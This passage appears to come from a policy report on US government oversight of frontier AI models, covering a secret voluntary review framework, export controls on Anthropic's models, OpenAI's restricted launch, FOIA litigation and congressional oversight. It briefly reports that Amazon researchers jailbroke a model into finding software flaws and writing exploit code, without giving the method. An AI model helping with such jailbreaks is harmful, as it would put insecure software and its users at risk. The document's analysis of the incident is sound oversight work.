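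The FRONTIER Act gives the commerce secretary wide discretion even over emergencies. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Such a risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". A risk can be present long before any harm is near, so a secretary could probably find an imminent catastrophic risk in many models that are very good at hacking. Commerce must apply any relevant testing methods it has published, but nothing in section 8 requires it to publish any, so the central test could stay as secret as the NSA's benchmark.

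Others think the bill gives the government too little power. Fathom wants officials to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. The LessWrong post similarly criticizes the bill for letting the government see a lot but act only on large events. It is hard to satisfy both these critics and Conner, because officials who step in earlier have to act on weaker evidence.

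Even so, a loosely worded statute would protect a developer more than the voluntary framework does. The framework rests on an order that creates no rights a court can enforce. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to give written reasons for a final order, and a judge could strike the order down as arbitrary. Judges may defer to the secretary on technical matters, but the secretary would still need a record to justify the order. The case for a statute therefore depends more on these procedures than on whether Congress can define a dangerous model exactly.

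### After the November elections

Democrats won control of both chambers on November 3, 2026. They hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a 56–44 Senate majority, according to Lau and colleagues. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Many of those voters may have cared more about data centers than about tests of unreleased models, so the result gives these bills only a loose mandate.

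The new majority takes over in January, and any bill that has not passed by then must start again. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December. By the end of November, Trahan was instead preparing a version that might go ahead without him. Lieu plans to push the Kill Switch Act in the new Congress.

Democrats can now decide which bills reach the floor, but they can't make law alone. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, four more than Democrats have. With every seat filled and every member voting, overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 more votes in the House.

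Trahan's changes may make those votes harder to get. The White House asked in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the tech industry wants one set of rules across the country. Letting stronger state laws stand pleases many Democrats and privacy groups but removes much of what a federal law would offer companies. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, who heads a tech trade group, said at a December 1 panel that the real question was whether there would be "a harmonized national approach or not".

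Democrats also disagree about who should handle AI. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. There will also be rival proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Senator Mark Warner, who may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee, has proposed a NIST-led process to test and verify AI models. Warner's plan comes closer than the four House bills to covering what the NSA now does under the unpublished framework.

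## Whether the voluntary framework binds in practice

Defenders of the framework's secrecy base their argument on developers' freedom to decline to take part. The text of the June 2026 order supports them, since it disclaims any licensing requirement. Whether the framework is voluntary in practice depends on what happens to a company that refuses. It is optional if the company loses only the benefits of taking part, such as a second opinion on its safeguards, but works as a requirement if officials would use some other power against the company.

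Much of the evidence comes from two episodes in June 2026, before officials had finished the framework. At the time, both companies involved publicly described what happened.

### The June 12 export control order

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use Anthropic's models to defend software. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

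The letter barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Department had often sent such letters, mostly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers with possible links to weapons of mass destruction, but Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

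The government gave the public almost no reasons. Anthropic said the letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had presented their evidence only orally. The company understood that the officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used one to make Fable identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Bessent, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

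Anthropic replied that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, restricting Fable did little to keep attackers from finding them. But Anthropic based this claim on its own tests, and officials have not published theirs, so outsiders cannot compare the results.

To get its models back, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what people ask a model and what it answers. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. On June 30 Lutnick, the commerce secretary, withdrew the controls, which had lasted 18 days. He cited his department's evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that a product reaches people who should not have it (Fox Business'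 *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the announcement). Fable returned on July 1, 19 days after it had gone offline.

Anthropic also agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively, according to a letter from Lutnick that was seen by Reuters and reported by DW. Anthropic's own list of commitments was longer. The company said it would give government testers expanded early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also said it would assign staff to work with the testers, contribute computing power for government tests and share its reports on attackers before publishing them.

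This sequence strongly supports the view that the framework is voluntary in name only, because a company under a binding order promised much of what the framework was supposed to obtain by consent. But Anthropic had been letting the government test its models for nearly two years, and US officials had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, so the order did not punish a refusal. A developer could cooperate with a review and still lose its model three days after release.

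### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when two White House offices asked it to limit the launch to a small set of approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On June 24 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. In Techopedia's harsher account, Lutnick reportedly warned Altman not to release the model publicly without prior approval, although no published rule required that approval.

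On June 26 OpenAI limited access to about 20 companies. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it confirmed that the government had requested the limit, but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default". It said the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer networks. OpenAI said it had agreed because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". That suggests it expected a slower or riskier route if it refused, although it did not say what it thought officials would do.

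Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the choice of customers. OpenAI wrote that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean that it only sent a list. But Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the companies, and that OpenAI had not expected to need permission for each customer. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* also reported that Altman told staff the administration would approve customers case by case. Altman had less need to be diplomatic with staff than OpenAI did in a launch announcement, so the account that officials approved customers is more believable. It was unclear what criteria they used.

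CAISI then ran more tests. Axios reported that the administration cleared a broad launch on July 7, and OpenAI scheduled it for July 9. The restricted period lasted 13 days, close to the couple of weeks Altman had hoped for. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. That is formally correct, since OpenAI had received a request and Anthropic an order. But OpenAI was answering the request while Anthropic's best models were offline because of a letter from Lutnick.

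### How officials can press without a legal duty

Even if officials make no threat, a fairly small risk of a shutdown can make companies treat a voluntary framework as binding. Suppose a developer has to choose between a 13-day limited launch and a full launch against official advice, which it fears might bring a 19-day shutdown like Anthropic's. If it counts only lost days, it should accept the limit when it thinks the chance of a shutdown is above 68% (13 ÷ 19). But taking a product away from people who already depend on it probably does more damage than launching late. If each day of shutdown does five times as much damage as a day of delay, the threshold falls to 14% (13 ÷ 95).

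Export powers create that risk most directly, because the Commerce Department can use them overnight, by private letter and with little court review. Procurement works more slowly. In June the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, was considering new privacy and security standards for companies that want to sell it AI. An agency could add participation in the framework to terms like these, and refusing would be expensive for a developer with large federal contracts.

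Control over partner lists affects who a developer's first customers are. On July 17 CNBC reported that the administration was deciding which organisations could use new models through Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's similar scheme. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House called participation voluntary but CNBC's sources disagreed. On June 30, the day the export controls ended, Anthropic had said it was still coordinating with the government on access to Mythos for more Glasswing partners. Officials seem to have kept some control over who could use the model after they lifted the export controls. If a developer argues with officials about a review, they might take longer to clear its next list of partners.

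Fear of retaliation makes each of these powers more effective. Developers may formally override the government's objections, but they know they could face legal and financial consequences, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after the company refused to drop limits on military uses of its models. After the export control order, people asked whether that dispute had contributed to it. Allies of the administration denied that it had, and an equally simple explanation is that Amazon had reported a problem with Fable.

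Companies can also come under pressure to join a voluntary framework because others have joined. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients that when most of an industry takes part, participation tends to become the standard of care, the level of caution expected of a responsible company. A company that stays out may then face informal pressure or damage to its reputation.

Meta's experience fits this pattern. By late June it was the only major US developer without an agreement to share its models for review, and officials were emailing to press it to submit them, according to a New York Times story summarised by Reuters. Meta, which had launched its Muse Spark model in April, said it hoped to sign an agreement soon, TechRadar reported. By August its staff were attending the White House briefing on the framework. Emails are a mild form of pressure, and Meta may just have been slow to finish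 its paperwork. Still, officials would not have pressed Meta if they did not care whether it took part.

### The case that the framework really is optional

June's events also have a less troubling explanation. Both involved models that were unusually good at hacking, and both came before the government had built the review process it had promised. A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, not because the administration had suddenly become more interventionist. OpenAI presented the limited launch as a temporary measure while it worked with officials on "a repeatable process for future model releases". If the framework replaced improvised requests with a review of at most 30 days, developers would have more freedom than they had in June.

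Developers also have their own reasons to take part. Government testers may find a weakness before an attacker does. Developers can also cite the testers' approval publicly, as Anthropic did when Fable returned, announcing that CAISI's researchers considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong. And if someone later misuses a model that officials have examined, those officials will find it harder to accuse the developer of hiding the danger.

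Some companies want the government to have more power than the framework gives it. In its statement of June 12, Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe models under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It complained that the export control order met none of those conditions. A company with that view would probably submit its models without being threatened, and might welcome a rule that made its competitors do the same.

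Officials may have kept intervening after they finished the framework, which would weaken this reading. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published on December 6, that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. VandeHei likens the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" and reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", although the framework requires nobody's permission and so gives officials no formal way to reject a model.

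VandeHei's claim would be the most damaging evidence against the White House's description if it were more specific, but he does not name the models, the dates or a source. If "several" means Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6, which it could, the claim adds little to what the companies disclosed in June. If officials stopped even one other model after August 1, they can no longer blame the lack of a settled process. VandeHei has no obvious motive to make the cooperation between the NSA and the companies look coercive, since he praises it as smart and proactive.

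### The case against any official sign-off

Some critics think the main danger would remain even if the rules were published. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Turner Loesel (2026) of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, responded in May to reports of a plan for agencies to approve models before release. Loesel argued that officials can extract concessions when only the government stands between a company and its revenue. The first concession may be reasonable, such as proof that a model will not help someone build a cyber weapon, but a later administration could ask the company to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy.

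Public rules would not remove this leverage, because officials could make improper demands without writing them into the rules. They could raise a legitimate concern about a model's safeguards, then let the company learn in a meeting what else would speed up the decision. A company in a hurry to launch has good reason to agree and say nothing. Published deadlines would make unexplained delays easier to spot, but outsiders would still not know what the two sides had discussed.

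Loesel's example is China, which in 2022 began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms. The next year it required security assessments of generative AI services before they opened to the public. Regulators then withheld approval until a model fitted "core socialist values", and registration became a form of licensing. This shows how a modest review can grow into control over speech. It is less useful as a forecast for the United States, because the Chinese state already censored publishers and broadcasters, and companies there cannot turn to independent courts.

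There is little American evidence so far of officials trying to influence a model's opinions. Bove (2026) reported that when the export controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. The change to Fable that Anthropic described was the new classifier, which deals with hacking rather than political views. But the classifier also makes Fable refuse some harmless requests it used to answer, so government pressure has already changed which software questions one model will answer.

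Loesel opposes sign-off but supports voluntary testing. He wants CAISI to keep evaluating models before release, and he approves of a proposal by Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Kevin Frazier that developers share models with new capabilities a few weeks early. These arrangements are close to the voluntary framework described in the order, except for the NSA's leading role. An opponent of all review could apply Loesel's argument to CAISI's tests too, since they also give officials leverage if a company cannot safely refuse them.

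A complete ban on pre-release review would also have a drawback, because officials who first learned of a serious danger after a launch would be left with only blunt remedies such as a recall. Ball said the June 12 order showed a willingness to remove America's best models from foreign use "arbitrarily and abruptly", which undermined the administration's own program to export American AI. Earlier testing ought to make such recalls rarer, but it didn't prevent this one. The government had taken part in testing Fable's safeguards and still acted on a jailbreak that Amazon found.

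### The request to pause cryptography research

A more recent test of whether developers can refuse government requests involved research rather than a model release. Starting in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption, according to VandeHei. On December 3 The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The request was already weeks old, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work.

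The framework provisions in the June 2026 order let officials examine a model and help choose its first users, but give them no say over which problems a company studies, so they do not cover such a request.

On December 5 the two companies issued a joint statement about weaknesses their researchers had independently found in some of the encryption that protects the internet, having consulted the government on "what to disclose and when", according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They had restricted internal access to the findings, kept their methods private, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in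 cryptography using unreleased AI*.

But they did not announce a pause. "Slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries," they wrote. AFP took this as apparent confirmation that they were still running tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, Khaleej Times, 2026). VandeHei considers it unclear whether all the companies stopped.

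The companies therefore seem to have done much of what the NSA wanted while publicly opposing its main request. If at least one of them carried on and suffers no penalty, that will be good evidence that a developer can refuse a request from the agency that reviews its models. As of December 6, it was too early to tell.

The episode also shows how little outsiders can learn about informal pressure while it is happening. The public knew that a framework for testing models existed but had no reason to ask whether the NSA was trying to stop a line of research. Until the newspaper report, the request was a deep secret in Pozen's sense.

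Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and leader of the administration's AI task force, responded to the joint statement by writing that it was critical that the companies act responsibly, "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". Less than ten weeks after the companies signed the accord, which carries no penalties, he was citing it to remind them of their obligations. Ropes & Gray had predicted that voluntary commitments would harden in roughly this way, although Clayton attached no penalty to the reminder.

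### What would settle the question

More cooperation would not show whether the framework is optional in practice, because companies may submit their models willingly or out of fear. A refusal would be more informative. If a developer declined to submit a model that officials wanted to examine, released it, and still kept its export permissions, federal contracts and partner approvals for the next year, that would be good evidence that the framework is optional. The evidence would be stronger if the company sold a lot to the government, because it would have more to lose.

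If a company refused review and was then penalized, the penalty would be harder to interpret, because the model might in fact be dangerous. It would help to compare the case with that of a similar model from a company that had accepted review. The two episodes in June do not allow that comparison, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both cooperated, and Fable was already on the market when officials acted.

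Documents could show sooner whether the framework binds in practice. The order does not specify what happens if officials still object when the 30 days run out, but the framework may. A dated list of reviews would show whether the government rejected or delayed any models after August 1. The emails to Meta, and the messages to OpenAI before June 26, would show whether officials mentioned export controls or contracts when they asked for cooperation. If they did, "voluntary" is misleading, but the White House's account is much more credible if they told the companies that refusing would have no consequences.

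Officials could also give that assurance publicly now, without revealing anything about the tests. They could announce that declining a review will not count against a developer in export licensing, procurement or the approval of partners, and that they will give written reasons, unrelated to the refusal, for any later restriction on its model.

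## Whether courts and Congress can check a rule they cannot read

Emails between officials and developers would show how freely companies can refuse a review, and the text of the voluntary framework would show what they agree to. When officials won't hand over these documents, outsiders can sue for them under FOIA and congressional committees can demand them. Judges can also strike down an unlawful rule, but only if someone it has harmed brings a case.

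### The lawsuit for the framework

On August 7, 2026, four days after the White House confirmed that the framework was complete, the Protect Democracy Project requested a copy from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security. In its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), the group also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority officials relied on, and it requested similar details about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House had launched in July under section 2 of the June 2026 order.

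Agencies normally have 20 working days to answer a FOIA request. They must expedite it if the requester mainly informs the public and has an urgent reason. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". It had a backlog of 144 requests, according to its quarterly report (2026), but had received only 13 new ones that quarter and processed 110. The Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security missed the 10-day deadline for deciding whether to expedite.

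Protect Democracy sued on September 1. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group said it was not seeking the classified benchmark or threshold, only "the unclassified procedural and contractual architecture". It argued that officials were applying the rules to new models every few weeks, so an ordinary lawsuit would end too late to matter. It asked the judge to order the agencies to finish searching for the records by September 15 and produce them by September 30, with a Vaughn index, a list describing each withheld record and the exemption claimed for it.

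The two sides reached an agreement in September, The Information reported. Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework, the documents identifying trusted partners, the GOLD EAGLE terms officials had given AI companies, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. It dropped its request for a list of participating companies.

On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal as of November 6.

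Outsiders can still learn something from the index. According to Bot Mutiny, it lists a seven-page Word document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, the day before the deadline. For the legal authority, officials pointed to the May draft of the executive order. They listed no separate legal opinion on the finished framework and nothing described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

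According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the other 28 records, dated June 25 to September 17, identify trusted partners "cleared" for pre-release access. The first date is a day before OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6. This supports the reports that officials approved OpenAI's customers rather than just receiving a list of them, though the summary does not name the model. Officials were still clearing partners more than six weeks after they finished the framework.

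The refusal took 12 weeks, which is quick by current standards. The national FOIA backlog reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and the Education Department took an average of 171 days to process a simple request, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. In November 2022, a researcher asked the Justice Department for an analysis of whether a central bank digital currency would need new legislation. The department refused in 2025, and a court dismissed the resulting lawsuit in 2026, according to the Cato Institute's *Why Is President Trump's DOJ Protecting Biden's CBDC Plan?* (2026). If a dispute over the framework lasted as long, several generations of AI models would come and go before it ended.

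### What the government has to prove

In a FOIA case the agency has to justify its refusal, and the judge decides the matter afresh. The judge may also read the disputed records in private, which would be easy with the seven-page framework. Officials claimed Exemptions 1, 3 and 5, and any one of them would be enough to withhold the framework if it covered the whole text.

Exemption 1 protects records that are "in fact properly classified" under an executive order. An official with the authority to classify must have decided that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to describe the damage. The information must also fall into a recognised category, such as intelligence activities or weaknesses in systems that protect national security. Judges give substantial weight to sworn explanations on these points, but the explanations must be specific.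 An official who swore only that publication would help adversaries would probably not satisfy a careful judge.

Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires or allows officials to withhold certain information. They have to show only that the statute qualifies and covers the record, not that disclosure would do harm. Courts sometimes disagree about which statutes qualify, according to a Department of Justice list of past cases.

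Officials relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which requires agencies to withhold "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that others share with the government. A company's report of an attack fits that description, but most of a framework that officials wrote themselves probably does not.

Exemption 5 covers internal government records that a private party could not obtain in a lawsuit. According to Bot Mutiny, the October letter invoked three privileges under it, covering deliberations, legal advice and communications with the president. To withhold a record under the first privilege, the agency has to show that the record came before a decision and was part of the debate over it. The agency also has to foresee actual harm from releasing the record.

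The White House had already weakened the claim about deliberations by calling the framework complete, and showing the text to companies may have weakened it further. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that papers exchanged between Native American tribes and the Interior Department were not internal, because the tribes were pursuing their own interests. AI developers also have their own interests in the framework. How much that precedent helps Protect Democracy depends on whether officials gave the companies copies of the text or only described it to them.

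The presidential privilege may be stronger because it can protect final documents as well as drafts. The administration uses it broadly. In November the Justice Department invoked it to withhold a memo by Pam Bondi, then attorney general, on the legality of accepting a jet from Qatar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration invokes executive privilege* (2026). A White House official called this "standard procedure" for cabinet secretaries' memos advising the president.

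But Bondi's memo was advice to the president, while the framework is a set of terms for companies. Sam Hammond, who filed his own request for the framework, argued in August that the cyber director's office and the agencies carrying out the order "do not have executive privilege" (Mitchell quotes him). A 2013 ruling gives him some support. A federal judge ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid because officials had circulated it as policy to follow, and warned against governing by "secret law". That precedent would help Protect Democracy only if the claim that the framework is classified failed first.

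### Whether the framework was classified in August

On August 3 a White House official implied to Axios that at least part of the framework was unclassified. Less than three months later, the government wrote that disclosing the withheld material could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) had pointed out that the June 2026 order does not classify the framework, but officials can classify documents without the president telling them to.

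Officials may have classified the framework after August 3. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order that governs classification, allows them to classify a document even after someone has requested it under FOIA. But they must consider each document separately, and the head of the agency, a deputy or a designated senior official must take part in the decision or direct it. If they classified the framework after August 7, the government should be able to name the senior official responsible.

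The official may also have been speaking loosely, or perhaps only a few passages are classified. Under the same executive order, officials normally mark each paragraph of a classified document to show which parts are secret. Exemption 1 gives no reason to withhold paragraphs that are not marked as secret. In September, TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* reported that the White House had argued that "aspects" of the evaluation needed to stay secret, a much narrower claim than saying that all seven pages did.

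The August 4 briefing makes it harder to believe that the whole text was already classified. Officials may normally show classified material only to people who have a security clearance and need the information for their work. Some company staff have clearances, so the briefing could have been lawful. But people who were briefed soon described the framework's scope to Axios.

The August remark will not win the case for Protect Democracy. Courts usually treat a secret as given up only when the government has officially disclosed the same information, and an unnamed official's comment to a reporter reveals nothing specific about the text. The remark could still help, because judges defer to an agency's sworn explanation when nothing in the record contradicts it, and here the White House has at least appeared to contradict itself. That would be a good reason for the judge to doubt the explanation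 and read the seven pages.

### Challenging the framework itself

Winning the FOIA case would get Protect Democracy a document, but overturning the framework would require a separate lawsuit. The June 2026 order provides little basis for one, since section 5 creates no rights that a court can enforce. A challenger would need another basis, such as the Administrative Procedure Act or the Constitution.

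The Act usually lets people challenge only a "final agency action". Under a test the Supreme Court set out in 1997, the agency must have finished making its decision, and the decision must determine someone's rights or duties or have other legal consequences. The White House's announcement helps show that the decision is finished, but government lawyers would argue that developers have no legal duty because they may decline a review. Courts have sometimes disregarded the word "voluntary" when an agency treated its guidance as binding. A plaintiff would need evidence that the agency did so here, and much of it is probably in the files officials are withholding.

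A constitutional claim could avoid the problem of final agency action. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had no power to ban books but sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable. A distributor stopped selling the books because it feared prosecution, and the court treated the lists as censorship. In 2024 the court unanimously confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies to suppress someone else's speech. A developer could argue that officials used the threat of export controls in the same way. It would have to show that the officials were trying to suppress speech, which would be difficult if they raised a real concern about hacking.

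Another obstacle is that plaintiffs must show they were injured. A security firm that officials did not choose as a trusted partner might have lost business, but it can't easily show that it should have been chosen when the criteria are secret. In 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law by lawyers and activists who feared that it applied to them, because they could not prove that it had. Protect Democracy made the more general argument in its complaint that courts "cannot review action they cannot identify."

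Short disputes may also end before a judge can decide them. Legion LegalTech, which makes AI software for litigators, sued the government on June 23 after the export control order cut off Anthropic's models. The government lifted the controls a week later, which probably left a court with little to order. The company's founder, Arthur Rothrock, later supported the FOIA case, and *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (Rothrock 2026) describes the company. Anthropic negotiated the return of its models without first winning in court. A large developer can usually get its product back sooner by making concessions than by suing the agency, which also has to approve its next product.

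Critics could also challenge how officials consulted the companies. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires open meetings and a balanced membership when an agency sets up an outside group to advise it. In November, three watchdog groups sued under this law over Project Meridian, a Pentagon panel on future weapons led by Elon Musk and others. Within three weeks, Judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered the Pentagon to preserve the panel's records, including drafts and messages, and described its work as "entirely opaque and closed to the public", according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). She has not decided whether the panel is legal. The law may not apply to the framework, because courts generally exclude meetings where companies give their own views without forming a group to advise the government.

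### Two rulings on Anthropic and the Pentagon

Courts have reached opposite results in the dispute over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

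The rulings concern different laws, so they do not directly contradict each other, but they suggest which arguments could succeed. Judges are used to examining why an official acted, and they can compare the stated reason with what officials said at the time. They are much less willing to second-guess the Pentagon about what endangers its systems. A developer would therefore probably do better by accusing officials of delaying its model as punishment for public criticism than by accusing the NSA of overestimating the model's hacking ability.

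Anthropic also had an advantage that a company under the framework might lack. It had received a formal designation, so it knew what the government had decided and under which law. If an official called a developer and suggested waiting another month, the developer would have no comparable decision to challenge in court.

### What Congress can demand

Congress doesn't need FOIA to get information from agencies, and the act states that it does not authorize them to withhold information from Congress. The October letter is therefore not grounds for refusing a committee that wants the framework, and neither is classification. Members of Congress can read classified material without a security clearance, and officials often show them secret documents in closed sessions. The law also requires agencies to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities,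 which could include some of the NSA's work on unreleased models, especially any operational use of them.

In 2026 legislators mostly made polite requests. Senator Ted Budd sent a letter in June about the halt to CAISI's reports. On August 3 Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly asked the administration to explain how it was limiting access to advanced models. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, according to MeriTalk. They warned that customers might turn to Chinese models if a "black-box" process could make American ones unavailable, and they called for a statute.

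If the administration replied to the senators, the reply has not become public. The day before the senators' deadline, Protect Democracy was still telling the court that Congress had not seen the rules. The senators had proposed a public answer with a secret annex, which would have suited the problem well, but the administration had no legal duty to accept. All five senators belonged to the minority party, which normally cannot issue subpoenas to compel documents or testimony.

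A 1928 law gives a minority in Congress slightly more power by requiring agencies to provide information to any seven members of the House's main oversight committee or any five members of its Senate counterpart. But it is unclear whether members can enforce the law. An appeals court ruled in 2020 that they could sue, but the Supreme Court vacated that ruling in 2023 after the members dropped their case.

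A member of Congress who learns something alarming in a classified briefing normally can't describe it to voters or to the companies affected. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in a debate, but their own chamber can still punish them, and the executive branch may become less willing to share secrets with them. A briefing would let a committee check whether the framework is sensible, but the public would have to rely on the committee's judgment.

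### When committee control changes in January 2027

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January, which gives them the committee chairs and subpoena power. Senator Ed Markey joked on election night about needing "to plant new forests" for all the subpoenas, Lau and colleagues report. Democrats have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to industry. They have also promised to investigate Nvidia and the administration's approval of chip sales to China, which could take up much of the same committees' time.

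A subpoena to an official may achieve little by itself. If the president claims executive privilege, a committee can hold the official in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute and has long declined to do so in such cases. The committee can also sue, but lawsuits are slow. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021, after Trump had left office. After a similar wait, a committee that subpoenaed the framework in January 2027 would receive it in early 2029, after the next presidential inauguration.

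Committees may get further by questioning the companies. The developers that attended the August briefing may have notes or copies, and they have their correspondence with officials. A company cannot claim executive privilege, and a nondisclosure agreement is generally no defence against a congressional subpoena. The White House could still go to court to block disclosure, and companies that depend on its goodwill might rather be ordered to answer than volunteer. A committee would have to arrange a secure way to receive classified passages.

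Export control records are easier for Congress to obtain. The 2018 export control statute requires the Commerce Department to give licensing information to a relevant committee if its chair or senior minority member asks. The full committee can publish confidential information if it decides that withholding it would be against the national interest. On November 19, Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released records showing that Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. Congress could probably learn much more about the June order against Anthropic through a similar request, though not necessarily about the NSA's reviews.

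Congress can also bargain for access to the rules. GOLD EAGLE depends on the legal protections for companies in the 2015 information-sharing act, which Congress has been renewing for short periods. When GOLD EAGLE launched, a senior official admitted that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged", according to Protect Democracy's complaint. Legislators could make a longer renewal conditional on seeing the terms of both GOLD EAGLE and the framework. A threat to withhold renewal is only partly credible, because letting the protections lapse would also discourage companies from reporting attacks.

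The administration may be moving some of the work further from Congress. N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad* reports that, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press, officials at CAISI were asked to report informally to a White House office. Administrations of both parties have claimed that a president's closest advisers do not have to testify to Congress. Committees have a stronger case for requiring testimony from Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, because Congress created his office and the Senate confirmed him.

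### Applying the four parts of accountability

The table applies the four parts of Bovens's definition to the framework.

| Part | The court in the FOIA case | Congress in 2026 | Congress from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | A list of records; the judge may read the text | No confirmed access to the text | Can demand it, but officials may resist |
| Explanation | Reasons for secrecy only | None made public | Can require testimony |
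| Questions and judgement | Only on whether to release the records | Letters, without the text | Hearings and investigations |
| Consequences | An order to release records | None so far | Conditions on funding or renewals; a new law would need the president or a veto-proof majority |

The FOIA case comes closest to meeting the first part, but the government only has to explain why it is withholding the framework, not why 30 days is the right limit or how it picks trusted partners. A judge who thought the rules foolish would still have to let the government keep them secret if an exemption applied.

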